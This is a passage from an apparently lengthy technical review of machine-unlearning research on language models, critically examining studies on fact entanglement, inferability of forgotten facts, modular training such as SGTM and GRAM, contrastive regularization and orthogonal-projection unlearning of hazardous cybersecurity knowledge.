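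This doesn't show that the algorithms spared the shared facts, because they hardly removed the unique ones. On the smaller test, the original model gave 4,688 correct answers by the strict criterion, and the unlearned models gave between 3,702 and 4,853. The original model may already have been more accurate on the shared facts because they appeared more often in its training data.

The audit also casts doubt on MUSE's own questions. Of the forget-set facts that those questions touched on, 47% were shared for the news and 84% for the books. However, Jiang and colleagues counted a question as touching on a fact whenever both involved the same two people or things. MUSE has about 100 questions, and they touched on 2,922 facts from the books, or nearly 30 per question. A question about Harry and Ron would match every fact that links the two, so the percentages don't show how many questions were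 unfair.

Jiang and colleagues leave tests of retained knowledge for future work, so their audit gives no evidence that overlap predicts collateral damage. In a small study by Xiong and colleagues, unlearning did more damage to retained articles that shared fewer names with the forget set, which is a reason not to assume that more overlap means more damage.

### Facts learned from the same passage

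Two facts can also be connected because the model learned them from the same passage, even if each appears only once. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, tested the effect of this by training models on identical facts in different arrangements. Their main dataset contains 862 facts about the families and lives of 100 invented people. They wrote these facts up in several ways, including:

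- a separate text for each fact;
- a paragraph about each person, with the facts run together;
- a paragraph about each person, with every fact in its own sentence.

In each case, the model was trained on three phrasings of every text. Wu and colleagues chose 100 facts at random and tried to make the model unlearn them using two methods, gradient ascent and task vectors. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model heavily on the texts to be forgotten, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights.

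They ran each algorithm at increasing strength and plotted the remaining share of the knowledge meant to be retained against the remaining share of the forget-set knowledge. Their score is the area under this curve. An algorithm that removed the forget-set knowledge and nothing else would score 1, and one that removed both kinds of knowledge at the same rate would score 0.5. Like a retain–forget frontier, the score doesn't depend on choosing a single stopping point.

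The table shows the range across four versions of the unlearning procedure (two algorithms, each given one or three phrasings of every fact to be forgotten). The last column is for a modified version of TOFU.

| Arrangement of the facts in training | Llama-2-7B, family facts | Gemma-2-2B, family facts | Llama-2-7B, TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate texts | 0.62–0.72 | 0.63–0.67 | 0.63–0.65 |
| Paragraphs, facts run together | 0.49–0.56 | 0.45–0.52 | 0.50–0.58 |
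| Paragraphs, one fact per sentence | 0.60–0.69 | 0.57–0.61 | not reported |

When facts shared sentences, unlearning was barely selective. Some scores fell below 0.5, meaning the model lost facts it was meant to keep faster than those it was meant to forget. Giving each fact its own sentence raised Llama's average score from about 0.53 to 0.64, which removed most of the difference between mixed paragraphs and separate texts. For Gemma, it removed about three fifths of that difference.

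This is unusually direct evidence about a cause of collateral damage, since the experimenters changed the training text and kept the facts the same. It also shows that entanglement can't be a fixed property of two subjects. A person's birthplace and career would be harder to separate in a model that learned them from one flowing sentence than in a model that learned them from a list.

Wu and colleagues suggest that a model learns facts in a correlated way when their wording is intertwined, but they didn't test this mechanism. The format may explain part of the result, because they used short sentences about single facts both to unlearn the family facts and to test the model afterwards. A model that had learned from similar sentences might respond more precisely to an unlearning request in that format, whether or not its facts were more separate internally. The experiments also covered only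 facts added by fine-tuning, so the effect may differ for knowledge from the original training.

Forgetting everything about a person was easier than forgetting scattered facts. When the forget set contained all the facts about ten people, models trained on mixed paragraphs scored 0.55 to 0.59 on the family dataset. This result is more encouraging for someone who wants a company to delete their whole record than for someone who wants only their address removed.

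Facts to be forgotten were also harder to remove selectively if the model had seen three phrasings of each instead of one. For Gemma, the range of scores fell from 0.57–0.66 to 0.52–0.60. When only the retained facts had three phrasings, the range rose to 0.65–0.70. But three phrasings also meant three times as many texts about each fact, so the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of repetition. Krishnan and colleagues had already found that repetition makes facts harder to forget.

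### Facts that follow from other facts

Deleting every sentence that states a fact doesn't prevent anyone from inferring it. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, therefore define unlearning by what a judge can still infer. They represent the model's knowledge after unlearning as a graph G, in which each fact has a confidence level. A judge f examines the graph and scores how strongly it supports the forgotten fact e. The algorithm achieves γ-knowledge unlearning if

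f(G, e) ≤ γ.

In the experiments, the score ranges from 0, meaning the judge can't infer the fact at all, to 5, meaning the judge can infer it with very high certainty. A lower γ is a stricter requirement.

Take three invented facts:

1. Anna is Ben's mother.
2. Ben is Carl's father.
3. Anna is Carl's grandmother.

Suppose an algorithm removes the third fact, and the model answers "I don't know" when asked about Carl's grandmother. A test of that fact alone would give a score of 0. But a judge who also asks about Ben learns the first two facts, which imply the third, so f is 5 and the unlearning fails for any γ below 5. To reduce the score to 0, the algorithm must also remove one of the first two facts.

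If the model has also learned that Eve is Carl's full sister and that Anna is Eve's grandmother, there is a second way to infer the answer. The model then has to lose at least two facts, one from each chain. The definition therefore implies a minimum of collateral damage, equal to the smallest number of other facts whose loss breaks every chain. This number would be a reasonable measure of entanglement, though Wei and colleagues don't propose it as one. It depends on the content of the facts, not on where the model stores them.

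A filter doesn't remove this minimum. If it blocks only questions about Carl's grandmother, a judge can still ask harmless questions, such as who Ben's mother is, and infer the grandmother from the answers. To prevent this inference, the filter would also have to block some of the harmless questions, which would reduce performance.

Inferability and the retraining standard can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a model should keep a fact. If the forget set contains only the sentence about Carl's grandmother, a retrained model still learns the other facts from the retain set. Under DUSK's rule, the model should keep those facts, but under γ-knowledge unlearning it may have to lose some of them. The retraining standard suits someone who wants to undo the influence of a particular text, while inferability is better for making the information itself unavailable.

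Wei and colleagues tested their definition on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 200 real facts for each model from YAGO3-10, a database drawn largely from Wikipedia. They asked each model whether related facts were true, and it could answer "yes", "no" or "unknown". They kept a fact if the model answered "yes" and the entropy of the three answer probabilities was at most 1 bit. They then selected the facts that formed chains of up to three links between the two parts of the target fact, and gave these to another language model, o4-mini, which acted as the judge.

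One target fact was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building in Toronto. Unlearning raised the entropy of the model's answer from 0.25 to 1.13 bits, so the fact no longer counted as known. But the model still affirmed that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place, with entropies of 0.51 and 0.44 bits. The judge inferred the target from these two statements. The inference is plausible but not certain, since the firm might have designed other buildings for the same company, so the definition uses degrees.

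Effectiveness is the average fraction by which unlearning lowered the judge's score. In most settings, it was at least 20% lower when the judge was given the related facts than when it was given only the target. For example, when Qwen was trained with NPO to unlearn sentences by updating a small set of added weights, effectiveness was 0.39 with the target alone and 0.24 with the related facts.

The evaluation counts the loss of facts that support the targets as success, whereas the usual definition of collateral damage would count it against the algorithm. In one NPO run on Llama, only 6% of these supporting facts survived, and many of those lost may have been true, harmless and worth keeping. The model's answers on other neighbouring facts stayed 94% consistent, but Wei and colleagues had excluded the supporting facts from that test.

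Damage and inferability didn't always move together, either. Gradient ascent on Llama reached an effectiveness of 0.62 in one setting, close to the 0.59 of that NPO run, but only 26% of the model's answers about other neighbouring facts stayed the same. The model's MMLU score was 63.3%, the same as before unlearning.

The degree of unlearning also depends on the judge, because a judge that reasons better can infer more from the same facts, so the score could rise without any change in the model. Wei and colleagues compared o4-mini with three doctoral students on 50 targets and found a strong correlation between their scores, although the judge sometimes missed inferences and the students sometimes overlooked them in large graphs. The judge also had to ignore its own knowledge, whereas a real adversary would use theirs and might need only one fact from the model to complete a chain.

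Other researchers include linked questions in what the model should forget. In *Erasing Without Remembering*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025) consider a model that must forget that Prince William is Prince Charles's son. They argue that it should also fail to name William's father and to give the birthday of "Prince Charles's son". Failing the birthday question isn't damage if the model can still give William's birthday when asked for it by name. A benchmark with only the question about Charles's son couldn't show whether the model had lost the link between the two men or the birthday itself.

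### Harmful abilities from harmless knowledge

Inference is a particular problem when the goal of unlearning is safety. Barez and colleagues warn that a model may rebuild a dangerous capability from harmless knowledge that remains after unlearning. A model that has unlearned a particular software exploit might reconstruct it from basic programming concepts, and a model that has unlearned one way to make a chemical might use the chemistry it still knows to work out another.

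If that is right, making a capability impossible to reconstruct may require removing ordinary knowledge, which would hurt everyone who uses that knowledge. The damage would occur because the same knowledge supports both harmful and ordinary uses, not because the algorithm is imprecise or parameters are shared. Removing the knowledge could also make the model less safe in some respects. Barez and colleagues note that a model without detailed knowledge of security flaws might fail to recognize and avoid them in new situations.

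Barez and colleagues argue that models can rebuild lost capabilities in this way, but they don't measure how often it happens. A graph of facts would also be a poor tool for measuring this. The judge in the grandmother example needs only two statements and a simple rule, whereas writing an exploit takes skill, planning and trial and error. A model could know every relevant fact and still fail to write one.

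### Connected facts within the forget set

Links between facts may also affect which forgotten facts survive, as Shah and colleagues found. The August 2026 version of their paper uses a framework called SKEB, which joins names that occur together in the source texts into a graph and scores each prompt by the names it contains. The score for a prompt x is

DWIS(x, R) = Σ freq(n) · 0.85^hops(n, R),

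where the sum covers every name n in the prompt. Freq(n) is the number of times the prompt mentions it, R is a set of prominent names, and hops(n, R) is the number of links from n to the nearest of them. DWIS stands for "distance-weighted influence score".

If a prompt mentions Harry Potter (a prominent name) and a minor character two links away, its score is 1 + 0.85² ≈ 1.72. Mentioning another character one link away raises it to 2.57. Every additional name increases the score, and distance has less influence, since a name two links away still counts 72% as much as a prominent one. In the Harry Potter graph, the average name links directly to about 55 of the other 1,295, so few names are likely to be far from a prominent one. The score is therefore largely a count of the names in the prompt.

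Shah and colleagues used two domains, the Harry Potter books and United States senators from 2000 to 2010, and four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. They compared two unlearning methods. WHP, named after the paper *Who's Harry Potter?*, trains the model to continue forget-set texts with generic wording. The other method is gradient ascent with a KL penalty. The table gives the correlation between a prompt's score and the share of the response that was factually correct.

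| Stage | Correlation with factual recall |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | +0.39 to +0.51 |
| After WHP | +0.16 to +0.33 |
| After gradient ascent with a KL penalty | −0.14 to −0.25 |

The correlations changed sign under gradient ascent in all eight combinations of domain and model, but they are modest. Squaring them shows that the score accounts for 15% to 26% of the variation in recall before unlearning and about 2% to 6% after gradient ascent.

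All the prompts concern the subject to be forgotten, so the correlations show which facts about it tend to survive unlearning. They don't show how much medicine a model loses when it unlearns biology. How hard a fact is to remove may not predict how much other knowledge is lost with it. Someone who uses "entanglement" for both resistance to forgetting and collateral damage would have to show that the two are correlated.

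Shah and colleagues attribute the change of sign to shared parameters. They argue that a well-connected fact shares parameters with many others in the forget set, so gradient ascent updates those parameters repeatedly. But they didn't measure parameters or gradients, and a simpler explanation is possible. Gradient ascent trains the model on texts full of these names, so a prompt that contains more of them looks more like the forget set and may trigger the suppressed behaviour more strongly, regardless of how the facts are connected.

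In each domain, a test for a causal effect used a language model to add names to 100 low-scoring prompts and remove them from 100 high-scoring ones. The table gives average factual recall before and after these rewrites.

| Change to the prompt | After WHP | After gradient ascent with KL |
|---|---|---|
| Low score raised | 0.11 → 0.69 | 0.13 → 0.04 |
| High score lowered | 0.74 → 0.12 | 0.37 → 0.62 |

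The row labels here follow the paper's text. Its main table labels the first row "Intervene to Low" and the second "Intervene to High", which suggests the reverse. The caption of a matching appendix table agrees with the text, so the main table's labels probably refer to where the prompts started.

In Shah and colleagues' own examples, rewriting a prompt to alter its score also changed its content. Their claim that these results prove entanglement causes the change in recall depends on the content staying the same. One prompt says that Ted Kennedy voted against "the bill" because of its cost. The rewritten version names the 2003 Medicare act, gives an additional reason for his vote and lists three other senators who supposedly joined him. One of the three, Paul Wellstone, had died in 2002. Another rewrite removed the names of four senators who sponsored a climate bill, so that the prompt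 became "Several senators co-sponsored the climate legislation."

The longer prompts give the model more clues and more true statements to repeat. According to the published instructions, the language models that judged each response saw only its text and estimated what percentage of it was factual. The tested model could therefore score well by copying correct details from its prompt, without recalling anything. The experiment shows that naming more people and events changes the answers, and that the direction of the change depends on the unlearning method, but it can't show that connections between those people and events cause the change.

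The recall values before rewriting are also puzzling. After gradient ascent, recall was 0.37 for the high-scoring prompts and 0.13 for the low-scoring ones. Given the negative correlation across all prompts, the high-scoring ones should have had lower recall. The prompts chosen for rewriting may not have been typical.

A stricter test would replace well-connected names with equally familiar but less connected ones, while keeping the number of names and the amount of information constant. Better still, an experimenter could train models on invented facts and vary how often the names occur together, much as Wu and colleagues varied the layout of their paragraphs.

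The score has some predictive value even if its causal role is unclear. Shah and colleagues combined it with three other graph measures, the unlearning method, model size and prompt details to predict whether a response would be factual. Their best predictor reached an AUC of 0.83 on new prompts. AUC is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen factual response above a randomly chosen non-factual one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. A simpler predictor trained on one domain and tested on the other reached only 0.65 to 0.69.

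Each graph measure on its own had an AUC of about 0.51. Pooling the results probably cancelled much of the signal, since a high score goes with better recall before unlearning but worse recall after gradient ascent. A developer using the score therefore has to know which unlearning method they will apply, even though the score is computed only from the texts and the prompt.

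## Experiments that change how entangled a model is

A measure of overlap can correlate with damage even if overlap doesn't cause it. When Zhao and colleagues compared forget sets with low and high entanglement scores, the high-scoring sets also contained more memorized images. Comparing subjects in a language model has a similar weakness, since one subject may be damaged more simply because it is more fragile.

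Comparing unlearning algorithms doesn't show whether separating two subjects' representations reduces damage. If one algorithm leaves the representations further apart and also does less damage, that may be because of the separation or because the algorithm changes the model less.

A stronger test keeps the texts and the algorithm the same and varies only the model. Wybitul and colleagues write that nobody had tested entanglement this way. Two earlier studies came close. Tang and Khanna compared image classifiers trained with and without sharpness-aware minimization, but which classifiers came out less entangled depended on the score used. Wu and colleagues changed how models learned the same facts by rearranging the training text, but they didn't measure whether this changed the models' internal structure.

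### Confining biology to a few parameters

Wybitul and colleagues used a training method called selective gradient masking (SGTM) to control entanglement. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Beyond Data Filtering* to remove dangerous knowledge. SGTM reserves a small set of parameters for one subject during training, so that a developer can delete them afterwards.

The biology experiments reserved a biology subnetwork made up of 1 of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units in each of the model's 16 layers. Attention heads combine information from different tokens, while feed-forward units process each token separately. Training treats articles in three ways.

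| Articles | What SGTM does | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| All biology articles | Sets the gradient to zero outside the subnetwork | Only the subnetwork |
| A random 10% of the others | Switches the subnetwork off while the model makes its predictions | Only the rest of the model |
| The remaining 90% | Nothing, so training is ordinary | All |

The last group inevitably includes some biology, such as a medical article that explains how cells divide. Shilov and colleagues found that most of this unlabelled knowledge also ends up in the reserved parameters, an effect called absorption. They trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only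 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage was smaller in larger models, across sizes from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

They then trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and deleted its biology subnetwork. Further training on biology took 350 steps to bring the loss back to an ordinary model's level, about as many as for models never trained on the biology articles. A model that had unlearned biology with RMU needed only 50 steps. This suggests that deleting the subnetwork removed most of the knowledge instead of hiding it. The model with the deleted subnetwork performed slightly worse on general topics, equivalent to about 5% less training.

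### Six models

Wybitul and colleagues kept the subnetwork in place and used SGTM only to vary how separately the model learned biology. They trained six 254-million-parameter models on Wikipedia, using SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the 9,689 steps and ordinary training before that. They put the SGTM steps at the end because they expected that even a few, if scattered through training, would separate biology strongly through absorption.

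To check that the models differed, they averaged each text's final-layer activations into one vector and scaled it to length 1. They compared the vectors for different subjects using the entanglement score, maximum mean discrepancy and a version of the Wasserstein distance that averages over random one-dimensional projections.

Biology moved further from the retained subjects on all three measures as the share of SGTM steps grew. The largest change came between 40% and 60%, so the six models formed two groups of three, one with biology less separated and one with it more separated, rather than six evenly spaced levels.

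As a control, they also measured the separation between the retained subjects and the adjacent ones (medicine, chemistry and earth science). SGTM treats these two sets alike, so their separation should have stayed about the same. It also grew, but only a quarter to a third as much as biology's on a logarithmic scale. At a third as much, for example, the control's separation would double if biology's rose eightfold.

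The researchers suspect absorption, because the adjacent articles contain more unlabelled biology than the retained ones. Consistent with this, biology separated only about two thirds as much from the adjacent subjects as it did from the retained ones. SGTM might also push subjects apart in general, which the control doesn't rule out.

### Less damage for the same forgetting

They then unlearned biology from every model with three algorithms: weighted gradient ascent, weight divergence regularization (WDR) and RMU. The algorithms were given no information about the subnetwork. The table shows how much more damage unlearning had done to the ordinarily trained model than to the three most separated ones when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

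| Algorithm | Damage to retained subjects | Damage to adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times as great | About 4 times as great |
| WDR | About 1.3 times as great, with overlapping errors | Slightly greater, with overlapping errors |
| RMU | About 4 times as great | No clear difference |

Weighted gradient ascent gave the strongest results. At every level of forgetting, it damaged retained subjects most in the ordinary model, and the six models fell into the same two groups as in the representation measures. The effect also extended to the adjacent subjects, which the algorithms did nothing to protect.

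The ratio of 4 for RMU is less important in practice because RMU did only about a hundredth as much damage as WDR. If WDR raised the retain loss by 0.1 in the ordinary model, RMU would have raised it by about 0.001. Separating biology would then reduce the increase by about 0.023 under WDR and by less than 0.001 under RMU. Damage to the adjacent subjects under RMU was also very small, and Wybitul and colleagues conclude only that they couldn't detect a difference at that scale.

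The model with 20% SGTM steps was the one exception to this pattern. RMU did about as little damage to its retained subjects as it did in the most separated models, although the representation measures put it in the less separated group. This could be because the researchers measured representations at the last of the 16 layers, whereas RMU steers the activations at layer 7 and changes only layers 5 to 7. Two models might have similar representations at the last layer but different ones in the middle layers.

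Chance is another possible explanation. The researchers repeated each unlearning run with five random seeds, but they trained only one model for each share of SGTM steps. The error bands therefore leave out the variation between training runs, and a second model with 20% SGTM steps might have fitted the pattern.

### What else the training changed

Since the texts and unlearning algorithms were the same for all six models, the change in training is the most likely cause of the lower damage. It's less certain that training lowered the damage by reducing entanglement. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't change entanglement without changing anything else.

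SGTM also trains the model to handle other subjects with the biology subnetwork switched off. An unlearning algorithm that disrupts the subnetwork would then do less harm to history, even if the final-layer vectors for history and biology were as close as before. The paper's definition of entanglement covers this case, since it includes shared representations, processing pathways and parameters, but the paper measures only the representations. The experiment is good evidence that some kind of shared structure causes damage, but weaker evidence that the distance between final-layer vectors does.

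The comparison at equal forgetting also has a weakness, because the researchers measured each model's rise in loss from its own starting point, and the starting points differed. If one model's loss on biology rises from 3.0 to 3.4 and another's rises from 3.2 to 3.6, both have risen by 0.4, but the models may not have forgotten the same amount.

Unlearning a different subject, such as music, from the same six models would help separate these explanations. If the SGTM models also lost less when they unlearned music, the training would have made them more robust in general. If the advantage appeared only for biology, the case for entanglement would be stronger. Another useful control would reserve the subnetwork for a random selection of articles instead of biology.

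The experiment covered one subject in small models and measured damage only by loss. A fourfold difference in added loss needn't mean a fourfold difference in wrong answers, as the comparison of perplexity and accuracy showed.

### Separate modules in larger models

Work on a related training method suggests that developers can also keep knowledge separate in larger models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), which builds on SGTM and gives each kind of dangerous knowledge its own module that a developer can switch on or off. The researchers tested GRAM on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, according to the news summary *Anthropic Develops GRAM* (2026). The largest would be about 20 times the size of the models in the biology experiment. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research,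 calls the results preliminary and says it hasn't used GRAM in any of its production models.

GRAM removes knowledge by removing a module. AE Studio, where most of the researchers work, says they compared it with ordinary unlearning and other alternatives. That comparison shows which method removes knowledge better, but repeating the biology experiment at a larger scale would require applying the same unlearning algorithm to models with different degrees of separation.

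### Pushing representations apart during unlearning

Training a new model from scratch isn't an option for a developer who already has one. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, instead separate the representations during unlearning. Their method, CLReg, adds a term to an existing algorithm's objective. For a forget example f, a paraphrase or altered copy f⁺ and a retained example r, the term is

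−2τ · log σ((s(f, f⁺) − s(f, r)) / τ),

where s is the cosine similarity between two representations, τ is a positive setting and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Suppose τ = 0.5, and a forget example has a similarity of 0.9 to its paraphrase and 0.7 to a retained example. The term is then about 0.51. If the similarity to the retained example falls to 0.1, the term drops to 0.18, so training rewards the separation.

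Tang and Khanna prove that a small step on this term makes a forget vector less similar to a retained one. The proof assumes the retained vector stays fixed, but a real update changes parameters that help produce both vectors. The proof therefore does not guarantee that retained knowledge will survive.

The table shows their results with and without the added term, for NPO and SimNPO, a variant of NPO that doesn't compare the model with its original version. The TOFU rows are for Llama-3.1-8B and the MUSE rows are for Llama-2-7B. The forgetting score runs from 0 for the starting model to 1 for a model that has forgotten at least as much as a retrained one.

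| Benchmark and algorithm | Entanglement score | Forgetting | Retained performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, NPO | 22.3 → 17.3 | 0.84 → 0.87 | 0.667 → 0.685 |
| TOFU, SimNPO | 20.2 → 5.9 | 0.91 → 0.97 | 0.673 → 0.698 |
| MUSE books, NPO | 0.36 → 0.28 | 0.37 → 0.41 | 0.523 → 0.533 |
| MUSE books, SimNPO | 0.04 → 0.02 | 0.94 → 1.00 | 0.609 → 0.599 |
| MUSE news, SimNPO | 92.2 → 11.1 | 0.45 → 0.88 | 0.478 → 0.424 |

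In the first three rows, the model forgot more and retained more, as expected if separation reduces damage. The last row has by far the largest drop in entanglement, at 88%, but retained performance also fell by 11%. Tang and Khanna write in their introduction that this drop occurred "without degrading retain-side utility", but their own results contradict this. Forgetting nearly doubled in the same comparison, so the extra damage could have come from the extra forgetting. Checking this would require a comparison at equal forgetting.

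Too much separation can reduce retained performance. In gradient difference on the news articles, raising the term's weight from 0 to 0.3 increased forgetting from 0.55 to 0.69 and barely changed retained performance. At a weight of 2, forgetting reached 0.92, but retained performance fell from 0.467 to 0.326.

CLReg also changes the objective during unlearning, so a benefit might come from the extra training signal rather than the separation. Tang and Khanna addressed this with a two-stage experiment on Llama-3.2-3B. They first trained the model for five epochs (passes through the data) with the contrastive term and the retain loss, but no forget loss. They then ran an ordinary unlearning algorithm for ten epochs. For the control, they ran the ordinary algorithm for all 15 epochs.

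Their overall score, which combines forgetting with retained performance, was 0.771 for the two-stage run with SimNPO and 0.734 for the control. With NPO, the scores were 0.704 and 0.654. This comparison is the closest they come to changing the model first and then applying the same algorithm.

But the first stage had already caused some forgetting. Extraction strength, which measures how easily a model can complete a forget-set text from its opening, fell from 0.89 to 0.43 before ordinary unlearning began. Utility also fell slightly, from 0.666 to 0.637. The second stage therefore had less left to remove, and we can't tell from the combined score whether removing the rest did less damage.

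Unequal forgetting also makes it harder to interpret an experiment with four unlearning requests in a row on MUSE news. Between the first and fourth requests, retained performance fell by 37% under SimNPO but only 3% with the added term. But the forgetting score rose from 0.56 to 1.00 under SimNPO and fell from 0.84 to 0.60 with the term. After the second request, when forgetting was fairly similar (0.81 and 0.77), retained performance was almost identical (0.406 and 0.405), so much of the apparent protection may reflect weaker forgetting.

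### Restricting the update

Another approach leaves the representations where they are and keeps the update away from those that matter. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, applies this to hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. The method collects the vectors that enter certain layers when a model reads harmless questions about similar subjects. It then finds the main directions of those vectors and makes the update ignore them:

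W′ = W + ΔW · P, with P = I − VVᵀ.

W is a layer's original weight matrix, ΔW is the proposed change, and the columns of V are the protected directions. P removes the part of an input that lies along those directions. Suppose the harmless vectors all lie along (1, 0) and a hazardous question produces (0.8, 0.6). P reduces the harmless vectors to zero and the hazardous one to (0, 0.6), so the update can change the layer's response to the hazardous question without changing its response to the harmless vectors.

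The guarantee is exact only for inputs that lie entirely within the protected directions. In the main experiments, those directions covered 95% of the average squared length of the harmless vectors. The other 5% can be substantial, because a component with 5% of a vector's squared length has about 22% of its length.

Ronchetti reports that the protected directions occupied only 8% of the dimensions in the layers chosen for unlearning, and argues that this leaves plenty of room. But that figure came from 100 harmless questions, while the unlearning experiments used 2,076. In another part of the network, the protected share grew from 4% with 10 questions to 27% with 500. Even if many dimensions are free, the hazardous vectors might still lie mostly along the protected directions.

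The main test of harmless knowledge can't show whether the method prevents damage. It measures "boundary accuracy", the share of 519 harmless questions that the model answers instead of refusing, so a wrong answer counts as a success. The four models, with 3 or 4 billion parameters, scored at least 99.6% before unlearning and at least 99.4% afterwards. In the one model that Ronchetti also trained without the projection, the score didn't fall either.

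That control also followed fewer hazardous requests than the protected model when the prompt included harmless examples. Ronchetti suggests that unrestricted training disrupted how the control processed those examples. This may be right, but the boundary test showed no such damage, and the published results for the control don't include an MMLU score.

The method did make some models refuse more. Qwen3.5-4B went from answering 22.5% of hazardous questions to answering 3.9%. But its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous cybersecurity fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%, so it still had most of the knowledge. Ronchetti acknowledges that the method mainly steers models towards refusal.

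Under the same settings, Granite-4.2-3B did lose much of its hazardous knowledge. Its accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 38.4% to 28.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but its MMLU score fell about twice as much, from 52.4% to 32.3%. When the protected directions covered 99% of the squared length instead of 95%, both scores fell less, to 33.3% on the hazardous questions and 43.3% on MMLU.
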